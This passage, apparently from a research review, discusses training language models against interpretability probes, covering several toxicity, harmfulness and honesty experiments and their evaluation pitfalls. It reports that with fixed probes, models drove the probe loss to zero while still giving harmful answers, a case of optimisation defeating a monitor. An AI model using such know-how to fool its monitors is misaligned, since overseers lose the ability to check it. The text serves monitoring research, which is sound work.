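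The objection applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025 because developers could lose the tools they need to check a model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that research on the question is reasonable.

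Much of the worry about letting a probe influence training comes from a difference between two kinds of loss. Training with an auxiliary head minimises −log P(y | h), which is low only if the head predicts the correct label y. Training with a safety penalty minimises the probe's harmfulness score, which can be low even when it is wrong.

Using a probe's score to select answers can make the score a less valid measure. Suppose the score is the true amount of a property plus an independent error, and the property and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Among answers that score 2 points above average, the property itself is on average only 1 point above average, and the rest is error. Selection alone produces this gap. Training can also change how the score relates to the property, which may make the real improvement even smaller.

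### Using probes to choose preferred answers

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to reply less offensively to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a linear probe picked the least and most toxic. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the least toxic reply. The probe only labels the data, and no gradient passes through it. For comparison, they also used a text classifier instead of the probe to pick the replies.

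The result was evaluated with the probes used in training, probes fitted before training but held out of it, and new probes fitted afterwards. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| Replies picked by | Toxic replies (%) | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
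| Ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity remained easier to read after training with probes than after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training favors keeping features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. But each result comes from one run, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 comments. The new probes' score of 0.770 is also suspect, because when new probes score below older ones, the new probes are usually poorly fitted.

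Another way to use a probe in training is to penalize its score directly. In one experiment, a model was trained on toxic comments with λ times a fixed probe's toxicity score added to its loss, and the gradient passed through the probe. Training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.974 for such probes after training without the penalty, but new probes could still detect toxicity, with an AUROC of 0.973.

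### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a larger effect when the probes change along with the model. The experimenters used two models that complied with harmful requests and one, Qwen3-14B, that often gave answers contradicting its own stated beliefs. At each step, the model wrote answers, and the probes scored every token, with a positive score z meaning harmful or dishonest. For a single probe, the loss was

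average of max(0, 1 + z) + β L_KL

The first term of the loss is zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless requests. Neither term uses examples of good answers.

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, so the score no longer measured what it had at the start. When the experimenters instead trained the probes further on labelled texts after every step, harmful answers became much less common. Honesty on the MASK test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little change in general ability.

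New linear probes could still read both properties afterwards:

| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B (AUROC) | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B (AUROC) | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| With an updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| With updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These numbers are good evidence that the training did not erase the properties. They don't show that the training worked, because new probes detected harmfulness about equally well after training with fixed probes, when the models still behaved badly. The probes in the table were also tested on existing labelled texts, not on answers written by the trained models. On the MASK test, new probes for dishonesty reached only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty,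 so these results don't establish what longer optimisation would do.

The behaviour also improved in ways nobody had specified. The models trained on harmfulness almost never refused dangerous requests outright. They often treated these requests as harmless, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The models trained on honesty still gave coherent answers.

### Training a network to stay readable

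The extra outputs that kept words readable in Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M are part of RECAP, a method meant to let auditors check a model's explanations of its own activations. They are linear heads that predict facts about the input, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. Their loss rewards correct predictions, so training does not push the network to make those predictions wrong.

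Dingeto took evidence from independent probes, never from the heads' own scores. On Pythia-160M, these probes read sets of 8 or 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control network without the heads. With 64 words and well-designed heads, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which makes perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 15% to 22% higher. That is a substantial increase, and the layer has only 768 activations to hold so many words.

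One version with 512 words shows why the independent probes were necessary. The heads' loss fell as intended, but new probes could not detect any of the words. Each word was rare, so the heads could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent". Weighting both labels equally in the loss fixed this, and new probes then reached 0.97 to 0.99.

Words without a head were no easier to read than in the control network. The model also may not have used what the heads made readable, since replacing the relevant activations barely changed its behaviour.

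### Keeping a measurement independent

The probe used for measurement needs its own weights, separate from those of the probe that trains the network, and its gradients must never reach the network. Researchers can fit it after training, or during training behind a stop-gradient. A control network trained without the probe loss shows how readable the property would have been without that loss.

Separate weights do not make an evaluation independent if the labels come from the training signal. In Wehner and Fritz's study, one text classifier labelled the examples for all the probes, picked the replies in the comparison method and counted the toxic replies in the final evaluation. The 11% figure therefore comes from the same classifier that supplied the training signal. Human ratings, or a classifier that played no part in training, would make the comparison with the probes fairer.

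The test examples must also be new, meaning that they were not used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports honesty on the same 100 MASK prompts that were used to select the most honest checkpoints. With 100 prompts, a score near one half has a standard error of about 5 points. If 30 checkpoints were equally honest and their errors independent, the best would score about 10 points too high on average. Selection could therefore account for part of the 16-point gain from a single linear probe, but hardly for the largest gain, which was 28 points. For harmfulness, the experimenters avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and testing them on another.
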